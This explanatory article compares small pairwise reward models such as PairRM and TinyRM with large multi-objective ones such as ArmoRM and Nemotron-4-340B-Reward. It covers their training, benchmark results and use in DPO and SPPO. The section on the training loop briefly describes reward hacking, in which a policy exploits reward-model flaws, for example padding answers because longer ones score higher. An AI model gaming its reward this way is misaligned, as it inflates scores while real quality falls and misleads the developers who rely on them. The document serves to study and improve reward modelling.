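# Small pairwise and large multi-objective reward models: accuracy, robustness and cost in reinforcement learning from human feedback

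## What reward models do and how the two designs differ

A reward model predicts how much people would prefer a given answer from a language model. Developers use reward models in place of human judges in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because training a language model by trial and error takes far more judgements than people could supply. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT.

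Reward models come in several designs, two of which differ greatly in size and in how they evaluate answers. PairRM, with about 0.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), takes two answers together and predicts which is better. ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, with 340 billion, take one answer at a time, score it on several qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and combine those scores into one.

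### The training loop

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the process into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then gather preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, by having it write answers and adjusting it towards those the reward model scores highly.

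The preference data usually come from paid labellers. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how a labeller sees a prompt and, most often, two answers, then picks a winner, calls a tie or marks on a scale how much better one is. Some projects ask for a ranking of four or more answers. Both formats produce trios of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. To build the reward model, developers typically take a copy of a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a number.

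These steps can be repeated. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ArmoRM, describes versions in which developers have the partly trained policy write new answers, label them with the reward model and train the policy on them. Any flaw in the reward model then affects every round. For example, if it scores answers higher for being long, the policy learns to pad. Overoptimization means training so hard on a reward model that its score rises while real quality falls, and reward hacking is the policy's exploitation of the reward model's flaws.

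Lambert now describes RLHF as one of several methods used to train a language model after its initial training, alongside instruction tuning and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for example by running a unit test on code or comparing a maths answer with a known solution. Such programs need a ground truth, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Tone, helpfulness and most open-ended writing have none, so learned reward models are still used mainly for these.

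### From choices to scores

Labellers supply choices, but most training methods want numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score r and assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

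The right-hand form is the logistic function. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Fitting the model means choosing parameters that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each trio, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

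loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss is about 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin add almost nothing to the loss, so training concentrates on pairs it ranks wrongly or by a narrow margin.

Only the gap between two scores enters the formula, so scores of 5 and 4 mean the same as scores of −2 and −3. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the loss, so a Bradley-Terry score is comparable only with scores for other answers to the same prompt. If an answer to a cooking question scores 4 and an answer to a coding question scores 3, we can't tell from those scores which answer is better.

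The formula also requires preferences to be consistent, which they may not be. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, then the two score gaps of 1 add up to 2, and the model must predict that people choose A over C 88% of the time. It cannot represent intransitive preferences, which run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). How often this matters in practice is a separate question.

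Some datasets contain ratings instead of choices. Labellers for HelpSteer2, for instance, graded each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The natural method for such data is regression, which trains the model to predict the ratings by minimizing the squared error.

### What goes in and what comes out

A pointwise reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a score for that answer. To compare two answers, a developer runs the model twice and sees which score is higher. The ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model works this way.

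A pairwise ranker takes a prompt and two answers together and returns which answer is better and by how much, so its output for answer A depends on answer B. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023), the paper behind PairRM, writes the pointwise scorer as f(x, y) and the ranker as f(x, y₁, y₂), where x is the prompt and each y is an answer. It also notes that swapping the two answers can change the ranker's result, a problem that pointwise scoring avoids. This can lead to position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the input.

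A multi-objective reward model, such as ArmoRM or Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, takes in a single answer and returns a list of scores, one per quality. Most training methods need one number, so the scores have to be combined, a step called scalarization. For example, an answer that scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 3.7 overall if the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, but 1.9 if they are 0.3 and 0.7. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward uses a weighted sum, while ArmoRM has a gating network, a small add-on that picks the weights based on the prompt.

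The word "pairwise" causes confusion because people use it both for how a model is trained and for what it takes as input. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model is trained on pairs of answers but scores one answer at a time. This is why *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) can describe the reward model of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT, as a pairwise ranking model, while Jiang and colleagues put the same model among those that score answers individually. Both descriptions are correct. From here on, "pairwise ranker" means only a model that takes two answers together as input.

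Generative reward models are language models that write out a judgement, often with reasoning, before giving a score or a choice. They can read one answer, two or several at a time, and *IRPM* (2026) classifies them accordingly as pointwise, pairwise or listwise.

### Three choices, usually made together

Choosing between a small pairwise reward model and a large multi-objective one involves three separate choices: how big the model is, how many answers it processes at a time, and how many scores it returns.

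| Model | Size (parameters) | Answers read at a time | Scores returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 0.4 billion | Two | One relative score |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry model (on Llama 3 8B) | 8 billion | One | One |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | One | 19, combined by a gating network |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 340 billion | One | Five, combined by a weighted sum |
| Pairwise Justifier (on Llama 3.1 70B) | 70 billion | Two | One verdict, after a written justification |

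The last row comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, in which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to explain which of two answers is better and then name the winner. This model is both large and pairwise, so a model that reads two answers need not be small. Lambert and colleagues also list an 8-billion-parameter pairwise model built on Llama 3. The ranker that Jiang and colleagues built before PairRM was small and pairwise, but it also computed a separate score for each of several text-quality metrics and averaged them.

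PairRM and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward differ in everything the table lists. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward has 850 times as many parameters, reads one answer at a time instead of two, and returns five scores instead of one. The models also have different base models and training data, which the table omits. Comparing them therefore can't show which difference caused a gap in their results. Comparing neighbouring rows is more useful. For example, ArmoRM started from the parameters of a Bradley-Terry model based on Llama 3 8B, so the two are the same size and both read one answer at a time, though ArmoRM's added layers were trained on further data.

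"Large" is also a loose term here, covering models from 8 billion parameters to hundreds of billions, a more than fortyfold range. An 8-billion-parameter model is large only compared with models like PairRM.

### Training methods and benchmarks

Several training methods use reward models, and the choice of method affects which design fits. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy writes answers and receives a reward for each. PPO then makes the better-than-expected answers more likely, limiting the size of each update. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward to discourage the policy from drifting far from its starting point. The penalty is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it grows as the policy drifts.

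Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and credits each one according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Developers therefore don't have to train the extra network that PPO normally uses to estimate the expected reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need a separate reward model because it trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected answers. It raises the odds of the chosen answer relative to a frozen reference copy of the policy. A reward model can still label the training pairs beforehand by deciding which of two newly generated answers counts as chosen.

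Best-of-N works without any training: the policy generates N answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one that the reward model ranks highest.

RewardBench and its successor test the reward model itself. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts across chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. A reward model gets a point when it ranks the chosen answer higher, so random guessing scores 50%.

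RewardBench's overall score has two versions. One averages the four categories, and the other also includes older preference test sets at half weight. On the four categories alone, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores 92.0 and ArmoRM 90.8. Including the older sets lowers the scores to 89.3 and 89.0, which narrows the gap from 1.2 points to 0.3. Papers report both versions, and scores are comparable only when they use the same one.

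RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains. For most of them, the model must pick the one right answer from four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Models score on average about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still reports results on the original as well as on RewardBench 2.

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test the trained policy. In AlpacaEval 2, a strong language model compares the policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons the policy wins, after correcting for answer length. Arena-Hard works in much the same way but uses harder prompts drawn from real user conversations. In both, the judge is a large generative model that reads the two answers together, so a policy's score depends partly on that model's preferences.

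### Three positions

Good language models now produce answers that differ only slightly. Jiang and colleagues argue that even people find it hard to judge such answers without comparing them directly, and that a pairwise ranker, which sees both answers at once, can pick up differences that separate scores miss. If they are right, a pairwise ranker should beat a pointwise scorer of similar size and training, and by enough that a ranker with only 0.4 billion parameters can perform well.

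Supporters of large multi-objective models argue that a single score can hide a bad reason for preferring an answer, such as its length, whereas separate scores let the model learn to distinguish verbosity from helpfulness. In the ArmoRM paper, Wang and colleagues add that people can inspect and reweight the separate scores. On this view, a multi-objective model should outperform a single-score model of the same size and hold up better once a policy begins to exploit its weaknesses.

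The remaining position is that both camps focus on the wrong thing, because what the labellers judged, and how carefully, matters more than the model's inputs or outputs. This was hard to check for years because choices and ratings came from different datasets. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues collected both for the same prompts and answers so that they could compare the two styles of training on matched data. If the data matters more, the differences between designs should shrink on matched data, and changing the dataset should affect the results more than changing the design.

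## The case for small models that compare two answers

Supporters of small pairwise rankers point out that good answers have become more alike. For example, two chatbots might explain how to cook chicken in almost the same words, except that one gives the safe internal temperature as 74°C and the other as 64°C. A model that scores each answer alone may give these fluent, relevant replies almost equal scores, whereas a model that takes both at once has the difference in its input. Jiang and colleagues expect the problem to be worst for short answers, which can differ by only a few words but greatly in how helpful, harmful or fair they are.

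The claim that a small model is enough rests on using an encoder, a network that processes the whole input at once and represents each word using the words on both sides. Most large language models process text from left to right, so they represent each word using only the words before it. When an encoder processes two answers together, every word in one can affect how it represents every word in the other. Encoders aren't designed for writing long text, but a ranker doesn't have to write any. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) cites earlier findings that encoders build richer representations than left-to-right models and can outperform them when computing power is scarce. Pan also doubts that judging answers benefits from size in the way that writing them does.

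### How PairRanker compares two answers

Jiang and colleagues built PairRanker to pick the best answer from those of different language models. They ran 11 open-source models on 110,000 instructions. Relying on one model would have worked badly, because even Vicuna, which came first most often, did so on only 21% of a sample of 5,000 instructions.

PairRanker takes the prompt and two answers as a single sequence, with a marker in front of each part. DeBERTa, an encoder with 400 million parameters, turns the sequence into vectors, and the vectors at the three markers represent the prompt and the two answers. A small network then scores each answer by combining its vector with the prompt's. Because the encoder processes the whole sequence together, each answer's score also depends on the other answer. The model's confidence that the first answer is better is the first answer's score minus the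 second's.

The training labels did not come from people. Jiang and colleagues used automatic metrics (BERTScore, BLEURT and BARTScore) that measure how closely an answer matches a reference answer. Whichever answer has the higher value on a metric counts as the winner for that metric, and the loss is

loss = −log σ(score of the winner)

where σ is the logistic function. A winning answer with a score of 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss, and one with a score of −1 adds about 1.31. The published formula has no term that pushes the loser's score down, which a standard classification loss would have.

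When PairRanker is trained on several metrics, it minimizes the average of their losses, which Jiang and colleagues call a "multi-objective loss". So PairRanker combined pairwise comparison with several quality scores a year before ArmoRM. But for their main experiments, they chose BARTScore as the training signal because it agreed best with ChatGPT's rankings, so we can learn little from those results about the version with several metrics.

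To reduce position bias, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers within each training pair. They also added the reference answer to the pool as another candidate, and found that five random pairs per prompt were enough, instead of all 55 possible pairs of 11 answers.

### Turning comparisons into a ranking

To rank more than two answers, Jiang and colleagues run the model on every pair in both orders and put the results in a matrix M. The entry Mij is the model's confidence that answer i beats answer j when answer i comes first. Here is a made-up example with three answers:

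| Shown first | Against answer 1 | Against answer 2 | Against answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | – | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Answer 2 | −0.8 | – | 0.9 |
| Answer 3 | 0.1 | −1.1 | – |

MaxLogits, the default method, adds up an answer's confidence values when it comes first and subtracts its rivals' values when they come first:

- Answer 1: (1.2 + 0.2) − (−0.8 + 0.1) = 2.1
- Answer 2: (−0.8 + 0.9) − (1.2 − 1.1) = 0
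- Answer 3: (0.1 − 1.1) − (0.2 + 0.9) = −2.1

The ranking is 1, 2, 3, but the model's two judgments of answers 1 and 3 conflict, because each answer wins when it comes first. Running that pair in only one order would have produced a winner and hidden the conflict. MaxLogits uses the size of the margins, 0.2 for answer 1 and 0.1 for answer 3, which puts answer 1 barely ahead on this pair. The large gap between their totals comes from their results against answer 2.

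MaxWins ignores the margins and counts wins in both orders. Answer 1 gets three, answer 2 gets two and answer 3 gets one, so the ranking stays the same, but the pair of answers 1 and 3 now counts as a draw. A single bubble-sort pass needs the fewest model runs, but it finds only a winner, not a full ranking. It keeps one answer as the current best, compares it with the next answer in both orders and keeps whichever has the larger margin. In the example, answer 1 beats answer 2 by 1.2 to −0.8 and then answer 3 by 0.2 to 0.1. This takes four model runs instead of six. For 11 answers, it takes 20 instead of 110.

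Jiang and colleagues got the best results from MaxLogits. However, its scores depend on which answers are being compared, so adding a fourth answer changes the totals of the other three. A MaxLogits total therefore can't be used as a fixed score for an answer, as a pointwise score can.

### How well PairRanker chose

To test PairRanker, Jiang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare every pair among the 11 answers to each of 5,000 new instructions, then ranked the answers by number of wins. The answers PairRanker picked had an average rank of 3.20, where 1 is best. Always using Open Assistant, the best single model, gave 3.90, and picking at random gave 6.14.

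SummaReranker, an earlier ranker that takes the prompt with one answer at a time, is a closer comparison. Its picks averaged 3.66, and its full rankings correlated less well with ChatGPT's than PairRanker's did (0.41 against 0.47). PairRanker's rankings also correlated better than those of BARTScore (0.38), the metric that had supplied PairRanker's labels, even though BARTScore had the reference answer to compare against and PairRanker did not.

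The advantage over SummaReranker wasn't uniform, since SummaReranker's picks matched or beat Vicuna's answers slightly more often (55.6% of the time against 54.8%). The two rankers also had different training losses, so reading answers together may not explain the whole difference in rank. ChatGPT, whose judgments set the standard, also compared answers in pairs. Jiang and colleagues could not afford a large human evaluation.

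In RLHF, the answers usually come from one policy, so they should be even more alike than answers from 11 models. Jiang and colleagues also tested this case by generating several candidates from a single model for summarization, translation and writing sentences that contain given words. PairRanker again beat the other rankers by a wide margin.

### PairRM, the version people use

PairRM came later than PairRanker and has a different purpose, although people often cite the PairRanker paper for both. It keeps the joint input and the small encoder, but its developers trained it on preferences instead of similarity to a reference answer. LLM-Blender's documentation for the model, *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, lists six datasets, which include choices between summaries, answers to research questions and chatbot replies. It describes all six as human preference data, though the ratings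 in UltraFeedback came from an AI model.

The developers checked how often PairRM's choices matched the existing judgements in three test sets. Auto-J's test covers tasks such as summarizing, coding and creative writing. HHH tests whether a model ranks helpful, honest and harmless answers higher, and the MT-Bench set contains people's votes on chatbot conversations.

| Model | Size (parameters) | Auto-J (%) | HHH (%) | MT-Bench votes (%) |
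|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 0.4 billion | 59.1 | 84.6 | 59.0 |
| UltraRM | 13 billion | 59.9 | 83.7 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Undisclosed | 61.9 | 88.7 | 63.9 |

PairRM's 59% on the MT-Bench votes is 25 points above random guessing, which scores 34% there and 50% on HHH. PairRM roughly equals UltraRM, a reward model more than 30 times its size, and trails the 2023 version of GPT-4 by three to five points. Within Auto-J, PairRM scores 53% on exam questions against UltraRM's 43%, but 62% on creative writing against UltraRM's 67%.

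LLM-Blender attributes these results to both the pairwise design and the training data. These figures don't show how much each contributed, because the comparison includes no pointwise model of the same size trained on the same six datasets.

PairRM also accepts only 1,224 tokens of prompt and 412 tokens per answer, for a total of 2,048. A token is a piece of a word, about four characters of English on average, so 412 tokens is roughly 300 words. That is enough for a short chat reply but not for a long essay or a detailed piece of code. The original PairRanker accepted even less, with 128 tokens for the prompt and 128 for each answer.

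### Training a policy on PairRM's choices

A ranker could agree with people on a test set and still produce poor training labels. In early 2024, Snorkel AI, a data-labeling company, tried PairRM as a source of such labels. It had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, write five answers to each of 20,000 prompts. PairRM ranked the five answers, and the team then trained the model with DPO, using the top answer as the chosen one and the bottom answer as the rejected one. The team did this three times, starting each later round from the model trained in the previous one.

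The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 14.7% to 30.2%. Using PairRM to pick the best of 16 answers to each test prompt raised it further to 34.9%, second only to GPT-4 Turbo on the leaderboard at the time. But the answers were also about 63% longer than before. Snorkel AI acknowledged that the benchmark's judge is biased towards long answers, that PairRM might be too, and that this could have helped the model's ranking. Correcting for length reduces the gain from 15.5 points to 9.3, which is still large for a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters.

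Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) makes fuller use of a pairwise ranker. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a game in which the policy competes against itself and aims for answers that no rival policy would beat more than half the time. The game needs only the probability that one answer beats another, which PairRM estimates, so it still makes sense when preferences are intransitive.

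In each round, the current policy writes five answers to a prompt. PairRM's comparisons give each answer y an estimated win rate w against the policy's other answers. SPPO then takes the highest- and lowest-ranked answers and adjusts the policy to reduce

loss = (log[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)] − (w − 1/2) / β)²

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and β sets how far each round may move the policy. If β is 0.5, an answer that wins 80% of its comparisons has a target of 0.6, so training tries to make it e^0.6, or about 1.8, times as likely as before. An answer that wins 30% has a target of −0.4, or about two-thirds as likely as before. The probability of an answer that wins half should stay the same. Ordinary DPO uses only which answer won, whereas SPPO also uses how often it won.

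The experiments used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, split over three rounds, but none of its answers. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results after the last round, with average answer length in characters. IPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model, and S-SPPO is Chen and colleagues' own revision of SPPO.

| Starting model | Training on PairRM's labels | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
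|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 17.1 | 14.7 | 1,676 |
| Mistral-7B | Snorkel's DPO | 26.4 | 30.2 | 2,736 |
| Mistral-7B | Iterative DPO | 22.3 | 23.4 | 2,189 |
| Mistral-7B | Iterative IPO | 20.1 | 22.5 | 2,760 |
| Mistral-7B | SPPO | 28.5 | 31.0 | 2,163 |
| Mistral-7B | S-SPPO | 30.8 | 35.1 | 2,326 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 22.9 | 22.6 | 1,899 |
| Llama-3-8B | SPPO | 38.8 | 39.9 | 2,066 |
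| Llama-3-8B | S-SPPO | 41.0 | 46.5 | 2,287 |

SPPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate by almost 16 points while its answers grew only 9% longer, so length can't explain much of the improvement. The trained model also beat Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scored 34.4%. These results are the best evidence that labels from a very small ranker can improve a policy about 20 times its size.

The training method also mattered a good deal. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO used the same prompts, ranker and procedure for generating answers, yet their length-controlled win rates on Mistral-7B ranged from 20.1% to 28.5%. DPO peaked in the second round and IPO in the first, while SPPO improved in all three. None of these runs used a larger reward model in place of PairRM. The developers of SimPO, another relative of DPO, later made that change when they relabelled their data with ArmoRM.

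PairRM's own training data included UltraFeedback, the source of the prompts for both Snorkel's model and SPPO, so it might do worse at labelling answers to other kinds of prompt. Its limit of 412 tokens is also a concern. An answer of 2,066 characters comes to about 500 tokens, so if the answers in training were as long as those on AlpacaEval, PairRM probably ranked many of them without their endings.

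### Overconfidence about similar answers

Chen and colleagues found that PairRM's judgments were least reliable when two answers were nearly the same, which is where it should be most useful. They measured the similarity between the winning and losing answers in each pair with a separate model that represents a text's meaning as a vector. Even for pairs with a similarity above 0.9 (1 means identical), PairRM often gave one answer a win rate far from 50%. SPPO treats the win rate as an exact target, so it pushed the policy hard to distinguish answers that meant nearly the same thing.

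They link this to signs of decline in later rounds. Between the first and third rounds of SPPO, the Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 31.0% to 29.8%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 8.01 to 7.93 out of 10. Both drops are small, and Mistral-7B improved on both tests over the same three rounds.

S-SPPO shrinks the win rate towards 50% as the answers become more alike. With a similarity of 0.9, a win rate of 95% becomes 50 + 0.1 × 45 = 54.5%. It also adds a term to the loss that keeps the policy's internal representations of the two answers apart. With both changes, the Llama model improved over the three rounds, from 30.0% to 31.5% on Arena-Hard and from 8.03 to 8.22 on MT-Bench. In a test with a different GPT-4 judge, shrinking the win rates alone raised the length-controlled win rate from 44.8% to 46.2%, and adding the loss term raised it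 to 47.5%.

Those gains are smaller than the effect of changing the judge. SPPO's Llama model scored 38.8% with one version of GPT-4 as judge and 44.8% with the other. Comparisons under the same judge are still fair, but a difference of one or two points is weak evidence.

Similar meaning doesn't guarantee similar quality either. The two chicken answers would probably have a similarity close to 1, and a ranker that was 95% sure the one with 74°C was better would be right. S-SPPO would weaken that correct preference along with the baseless ones. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that PairRM's labels contained enough baseless preferences for this to help overall. That weakens the claim that a small encoder can reliably judge subtle differences, though the cause could be PairRM's size, its training data or the pairwise design.

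### TinyRM and small specialists

PairRM's encoder dates from 2021, and newer encoders have made better small rankers possible. Pan built TinyRM on ModernBERT, an encoder from 2024, in versions with 150 million and 400 million parameters. The input contains an instruction such as "Which response is safer?", then both answers, then a sentence that names the better answer by number, with the number left blank for the model to fill in. Pan found that this format worked much better than adding a scoring layer, which is the usual approach, or labeling every token as belonging to a good or bad answer. Encoders learn language by filling in missing words, so this format stays close to their original training.

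She trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, and one model for all three. The table compares their accuracy on RewardBench with that of Llama3-SteerLM-RM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores several qualities.

| Model | Size (parameters) | Chat (%) | Reasoning (%) | Safety (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
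| TinyRM specialists | 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| TinyRM, one model for all domains | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The reasoning specialist slightly outscores a model 175 times its size. Pan trained it with DoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters in place and trains a much smaller set of adjustments, and this worked better than retraining all the parameters. She takes this as a sign that the encoder already had much of the ability it needed. Size alone doesn't determine reasoning accuracy. An older OpenAssistant reward model, also with 400 million parameters and built on the same encoder as PairRM, gets 38.5% on reasoning, which is worse than guessing.

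Pan acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because TinyRM saw both answers at once, while the official RewardBench evaluation has models score each answer separately. She argues that developers could often show a model both answers in practice, which is true when they are choosing between candidates. Pan also merges RewardBench's two chat categories into one, which slightly favors TinyRM by giving less weight to the specialists' weakest area. Restoring the usual weight would widen the gap with the 70-billion-parameter model from 4.6 points to about 6.

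Small models do worse than large ones on chat, which weakens the case for them because developers most need a learned reward model for open-ended conversation. Pan suspects that large models do better because they have already been trained on conversation. When she gave her chat specialist some conversational training, its chat accuracy rose from 78.8% to 83.9%. She also blames a shortage of good public chat preference data. The chat specialist had about 180,000 training pairs, more than three times as many as the reasoning specialist, so the problem must be the quality of the data.

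*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) also uses a small encoder to reward open-ended writing. Its 150-million-parameter model, PrefBERT, compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and returns a score between 0 and 1, which GRPO uses as the reward. However, PrefBERT isn't a pairwise ranker, and it needs a good reference answer for every prompt in advance.

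Specialization improved accuracy more than size did in Pan's experiments. The 150-million-parameter specialists beat the 400-million-parameter model for all domains by 2.8 points on average, and the larger specialists beat it by 10.8. This fits Snorkel AI's view that businesses should train small reward models for their own tasks with help from their own experts. Specialists are less suited to a general chatbot, because a developer would have to identify the type of each prompt and send it to the right one. Pan tried to avoid this by averaging the specialists' parameters, but could not get a merged model that performed well in every domain.

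## The case for large models that score several qualities

Pan needed separate small models for chat, reasoning and safety, because one small model for all three did much worse. Supporters of large multi-objective models want one network that can judge every kind of answer and score each quality separately. They argue that a label showing only which answer won omits most of what the labeller noticed, and that people can check and adjust separate scores. They also expect larger models to do better on hard comparisons.

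### What a single label leaves out

In the ArmoRM paper, Wang and colleagues give the example of two pairs of answers, one rated 1 and 5 and the other rated 2 and 3. When developers turn these ratings into choices, both pairs get the same label, which records only that the second answer won. A model trained on those labels can't learn that the first pair had a much wider gap. The labels also don't record why an answer won, so if longer answers usually win, the model may learn to reward length itself.

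Separate ratings keep this information. HelpSteer2, Nvidia's dataset of 10,681 prompts with two answers each, rates every answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- Helpfulness: how well the answer gives the user what they wanted
- Correctness: whether the facts are right and nothing necessary is missing
- Coherence: whether the answer is clear and consistent
- Complexity: how much education or expertise the language suggests
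- Verbosity: how long and detailed the answer is, given what the prompt asked for

One example in the labelling guide is a yes-or-no question on whether a paragraph about a song contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. The answer "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" is just as correct and coherent, but gets 3 for helpfulness, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. With a single label, labellers would record only that the shorter answer is better.

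Reliable ratings took a lot of work. Nvidia used about 1,000 labellers in the United States. At least three rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Nvidia and its contractor, Scale AI, threw out about half of the ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the initial collection to 0.79 in the final dataset. Agreement on coherence and complexity reached only 0.43, so the model learns those attributes from noisier data.

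The five attributes also overlap. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness, which makes them almost the same measure. Verbosity has almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06), so training a model on these ratings should do little to make it favour longer answers.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built UltraFeedback, one of PairRM's six training datasets, by collecting about 64,000 instructions and having four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 rated the four answers together, scoring each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a separate step, GPT-4 gave each answer one overall grade.

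Cui and colleagues trained two versions of UltraRM, their 13-billion-parameter reward model. They trained one on the average of the four ratings and the other on the overall grade, and kept the rest of the training data the same. The first version matched people's choices 71.0% of the time across four test sets, and the second 69.9%. Most of the gap came from one test set of research questions, where the scores were 65.2% and 62.0%.

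Cui and colleagues suggest that the detailed ratings may be more precise. But they point out that GPT-4 received all four answers at once for the detailed ratings and only one at a time for the overall grades, which may have made the grades less consistent. That explanation would support the argument for pairwise rankers, which compare answers side by side. Both versions of UltraRM also return a single score, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of detailed labels than for that of separate outputs.

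### Nemotron-4-340B-Reward

Nvidia built this model from a language model with 340 billion parameters. A new final layer turns the network's representation of the finished answer, a list of 18,432 numbers, into five scores. Nvidia trained the model by regression on HelpSteer2's ratings. If labellers gave an answer 4 for helpfulness, a prediction of 3 adds 1 to the squared error and a prediction of 2 adds 4. Labellers used the same scale for every prompt, so developers can compare the model's scores across prompts, which they can't do with Bradley-Terry scores.

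To get a single reward, developers take a weighted sum. The model card, Nvidia's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, recommends these weights:

reward = 0.30 × helpfulness + 0.74 × correctness + 0.46 × coherence + 0.47 × complexity − 0.33 × verbosity

If the model gave the two answers about the song exactly the ratings in the labelling guide, "No" would get a reward of 6.00 and the full sentence 5.51. A developer who wanted a chattier assistant could set the weight on verbosity to 0, and the full sentence would then score higher, at 6.17 to 6.00. Changing the weights doesn't require new labels or retraining the reward model.

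People can also criticize weights they can see. Complexity has a larger weight than helpfulness, even though labellers' ratings of the two had a correlation of only 0.18. A developer making a tutor for young children might well want a lower weight on complexity.

Wang and colleagues searched for the best combination of weights. For a smaller model built on Llama 3 70B, they chose the weights that best separated the chosen and rejected answers in RewardBench. If they did the same for the 340-billion-parameter model, its RewardBench score partly reflects tuning on that benchmark.

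The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* claims that models that score several qualities separate helpfulness from length better than pairwise ranking models do, and that they pick up finer differences between similar answers. "Pairwise" here refers to Bradley-Terry models. Nvidia wasn't comparing its model with one that takes two answers together, as PairRanker does, so its claim doesn't contradict what Jiang and colleagues claim for PairRanker. Nvidia published no test of both kinds of training on the same data until *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

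### How ArmoRM turns 19 scores into one

ArmoRM has about one-fortieth as many parameters as Nvidia's model but returns almost four times as many scores. Its developers started with a Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B, removed the layer that produced its single score and froze the rest, known as the backbone. They then added a layer that turns the backbone's representation of a prompt and answer into 19 scores, one per objective. They trained this layer with a regression loss:

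loss = sum of (predicted score − rating)² over the objectives that have a rating

The ratings came from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples in total. HelpSteer (the forerunner of HelpSteer2), UltraFeedback and a coding version of UltraFeedback supplied five objectives each, and four other datasets supplied one each, such as whether an answer is safe. The eighth dataset, on maths, shared an objective with UltraFeedback. The developers rescaled all ratings to a range of 0 to 1.

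No answer had all 19 ratings. An answer from HelpSteer, for example, had five, so the developers left the other 14 out of the loss. They kept similar objectives separate when the ratings came from different judges, so ArmoRM has one helpfulness score that predicts the ratings of HelpSteer's human labellers and another that predicts GPT-4's. Because the backbone was frozen, this stage was ordinary linear regression, which they ran on a CPU.

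Most of the 19 scores turned out to be higher for wordier answers. Nvidia deals with this through its negative weight on verbosity, but ArmoRM's gating network can't produce negative weights. The developers therefore correct each score r before combining them:

r′ = r − λ × r_verbose

Here r_verbose is the model's own verbosity score for the answer. The developers chose λ separately for each objective so that the corrected scores had no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. Suppose λ is 0.5 for helpfulness. A wordy answer that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for verbosity drops to 0.5, while a concise one that scores 0.7 and 0.2 drops to 0.6 and now ranks higher.

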